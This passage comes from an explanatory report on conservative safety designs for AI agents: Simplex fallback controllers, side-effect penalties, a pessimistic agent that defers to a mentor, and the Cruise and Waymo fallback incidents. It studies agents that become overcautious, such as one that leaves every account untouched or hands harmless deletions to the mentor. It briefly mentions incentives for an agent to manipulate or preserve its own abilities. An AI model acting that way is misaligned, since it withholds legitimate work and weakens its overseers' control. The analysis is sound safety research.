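If the designers have proved that the safety controller and the switching rule are correct, the system stays safe whatever the advanced controller does. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. Its safety controller is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up. Performance suffers because the safety controller does the job less well and a cautious switching rule will often switch when it doesn't need to. *Towards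 Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) reduces that loss by switching back to the advanced controller once the system is safe and stable.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original design protects only against faults in the advanced controller. An error in the safety controller or the decision module removes the guarantee. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calls the switching rule the main challenge, because designers must draw a clear line between safe and unsafe states. They can calculate much of that line for a car from speeds and distances, but for the office agent they would need to know which deletions an administrator could still repair. That depends on the same unseen jobs and backups as the original forecast.

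### Penalties for side effects

Developers can also build caution into the agent's goal, so that it prefers actions that leave more options open. *Relative reachability* penalizes an agent for making states harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) measures how easily an agent in state *s̃* can reach state *s* as:

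*R*(*s̃*; *s*) = the highest achievable average of *γ*ᴺ

Here *N* is the number of steps it takes to reach a state, and *γ* is at most 1. If *γ* is 0.9, a state one step away scores 0.9, a state ten steps away scores 0.35, and a state that can't be reached scores 0. Disabling finance-02 leaves the state "finance-02 works" one step away, while deleting it without a backup makes that state unreachable. The penalty is the average drop in score across all states.

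Attainable utility preservation uses goals in place of states. The designer picks several auxiliary goals, and *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) measures how well the agent could achieve goal *i* after taking action *a*. If *a*₀ is the action of doing nothing and *r* the ordinary reward, the agent maximizes:

*r*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × Σ |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*₀)|

Published versions also divide the sum by a scale factor. Take three auxiliary goals for the office agent, with invented values.

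| | Do nothing | Disable | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign in as finance-02 next month | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Read its files | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Store a large new file | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Total change from doing nothing | – | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| Reward for the clean-up | 0 | 8 | 10 |

The agent deletes the account if *λ* is below about 1.2, disables it if *λ* is between 1.2 and 40, and does nothing if *λ* is above 40. The extra storage space counts against deletion even though it is a gain. According to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, penalizing changes in both directions helps avoid giving the agent an incentive to manipulate or preserve particular abilities.

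The agent in this example chooses well without knowing about the payment run, because deletion removes the ability to sign in, whatever that ability was for. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) argues more generally that protecting the ability to pursue arbitrary goals often protects the ability to pursue the right one, which the designer may have failed to specify. In the paper's tests on gridworlds (small simulated grids), even randomly generated auxiliary goals made agents careful but still effective. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) also describes these tests.

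The paper proves that a standard learning method, Q-learning, converges for these agents, so learning settles on definite values, but the resulting behaviour could still be harmful. The agent calculates each *Qᵢ* from its own picture of the world, so if it wrongly believes that a backup exists, it will judge deletion to be nearly as reversible as disabling. The penalty is also the same for finance-02 as for an account that really is unused, because deleting either one removes a login. With a large *λ*, the agent would therefore leave all forty accounts in place. *Calibrating Conservatism* uses its conformal method to adjust *λ* as the agent works instead of fixing it in advance.

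### Pessimistic agents that defer to a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealized agent that avoids new kinds of harm without a description of them. It works with a mentor, who may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. At each step:

1. The agent ranks its world models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they account for more than a share *β* of its belief.
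2. It finds the plan whose worst expected reward across those models is highest.
3. It draws one world model and one guess about the mentor's behaviour at random from its beliefs, and estimates the reward if the mentor took over.
4. If that estimate beats the plan's worst case by more than a random margin, or if every plan has a worst case of zero, the mentor chooses the action.

Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking the mentor falls towards zero. Their safety theorem concerns any event *E* that has never happened, provided that a program within certain computing limits could recognize it from the history and the next action. The probability that the agent never causes *E* for the first time is at least:

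1 − (1 − *β*) / *w*

The number *w* is the prior probability of one particular model, which matches the real world until *E* happens and then gives zero reward forever. Any observation made before *E* counts equally for or against this model and the true model, so the agent keeps this model in its set if *β* is high enough. Any plan that brings about *E* has a worst case of zero, so the agent chooses something else or asks the mentor.

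For the office agent, *E* could be the deletion of finance-02. Even without knowing about the payment run, the agent would not delete the account, because nobody had done so before. This method could handle a danger missing from every forecast, which few others can do.

It needs strong assumptions, though. The real world and the mentor's real policy must both be among the possibilities the agent considers, and the rewards it observes must stay above some positive minimum. *β* may have to be extremely high. If *w* is one in a million, 95% assurance requires models that cover all but one part in 20 million of the agent's belief. Cohen and Hutter offer no practical algorithm for a powerful agent of this kind. Their performance results hold only in the limit, so they don't establish how many questions the mentor would have to answer first.

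The agent also loses useful actions, because the theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones. Deleting an account that really is unused is as unprecedented as deleting finance-02, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would leave both to the mentor. The agent can still improve on the mentor in familiar situations. In one example, the mentor flips a coin between two actions, one of which earns twice the reward, and the agent learns to pick the better one more than half the time. But the guarantee doesn't cover the mentor's own choices. A manager acting as mentor who has never heard of the stored key may delete finance-02 when asked.

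### Cruise and Waymo: fallbacks in traffic

Driverless cars have used fallbacks on public roads for years, and two incidents in San Francisco show how a fallback can fail. On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her, then stopped. After a collision, Cruise's software either kept the car where it was or pulled it over out of traffic, depending partly on where the impact had been. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software misclassified this collision as a side impact and tried to pull over. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) describes how the car dragged the woman 20 feet, which she survived.

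General Motors commissioned an analysis from the engineering firm Exponent, which found three errors: the software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and had the car's own position wrong (Carrier Management, 2024). Pulling over is a sensible fallback after many collisions, but here it relied on the same faulty picture of the scene that made a fallback necessary. Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and wrote that the corrected version would have kept the car still. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles, which is too rare for ordinary test driving to reveal.

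On December 20, 2025, stopped robotaxis became a danger in San Francisco after a power cut hit nearly a third of the city and put out traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote operator that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed. Some waited in the road and added to the congestion. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

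Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. A request for help causes little delay when requests arrive one at a time. Suppose operators can answer 40 requests a minute and normally receive 10. If a power cut raises the number received to 60, the backlog grows by 20 a minute, and after an hour a car that asks for help waits half an hour for an answer.

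Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out the mobile networks that robotaxis use to contact remote operators. Waymo's account mentions only the backlog, so it is unclear how much lost connections contributed. Some robotaxis also blocked others. A commentary from Stanford CIS notes that freeing them may require moving particular cars first, which is hard if remote operators handle each car separately. Waymo has since begun giving its cars information about regional outages so that they can proceed more readily.

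An office agent that sends its questions by email has a similar weakness, because if one of the forty deletions disables the mail system, the agent can no longer ask anyone about the rest.
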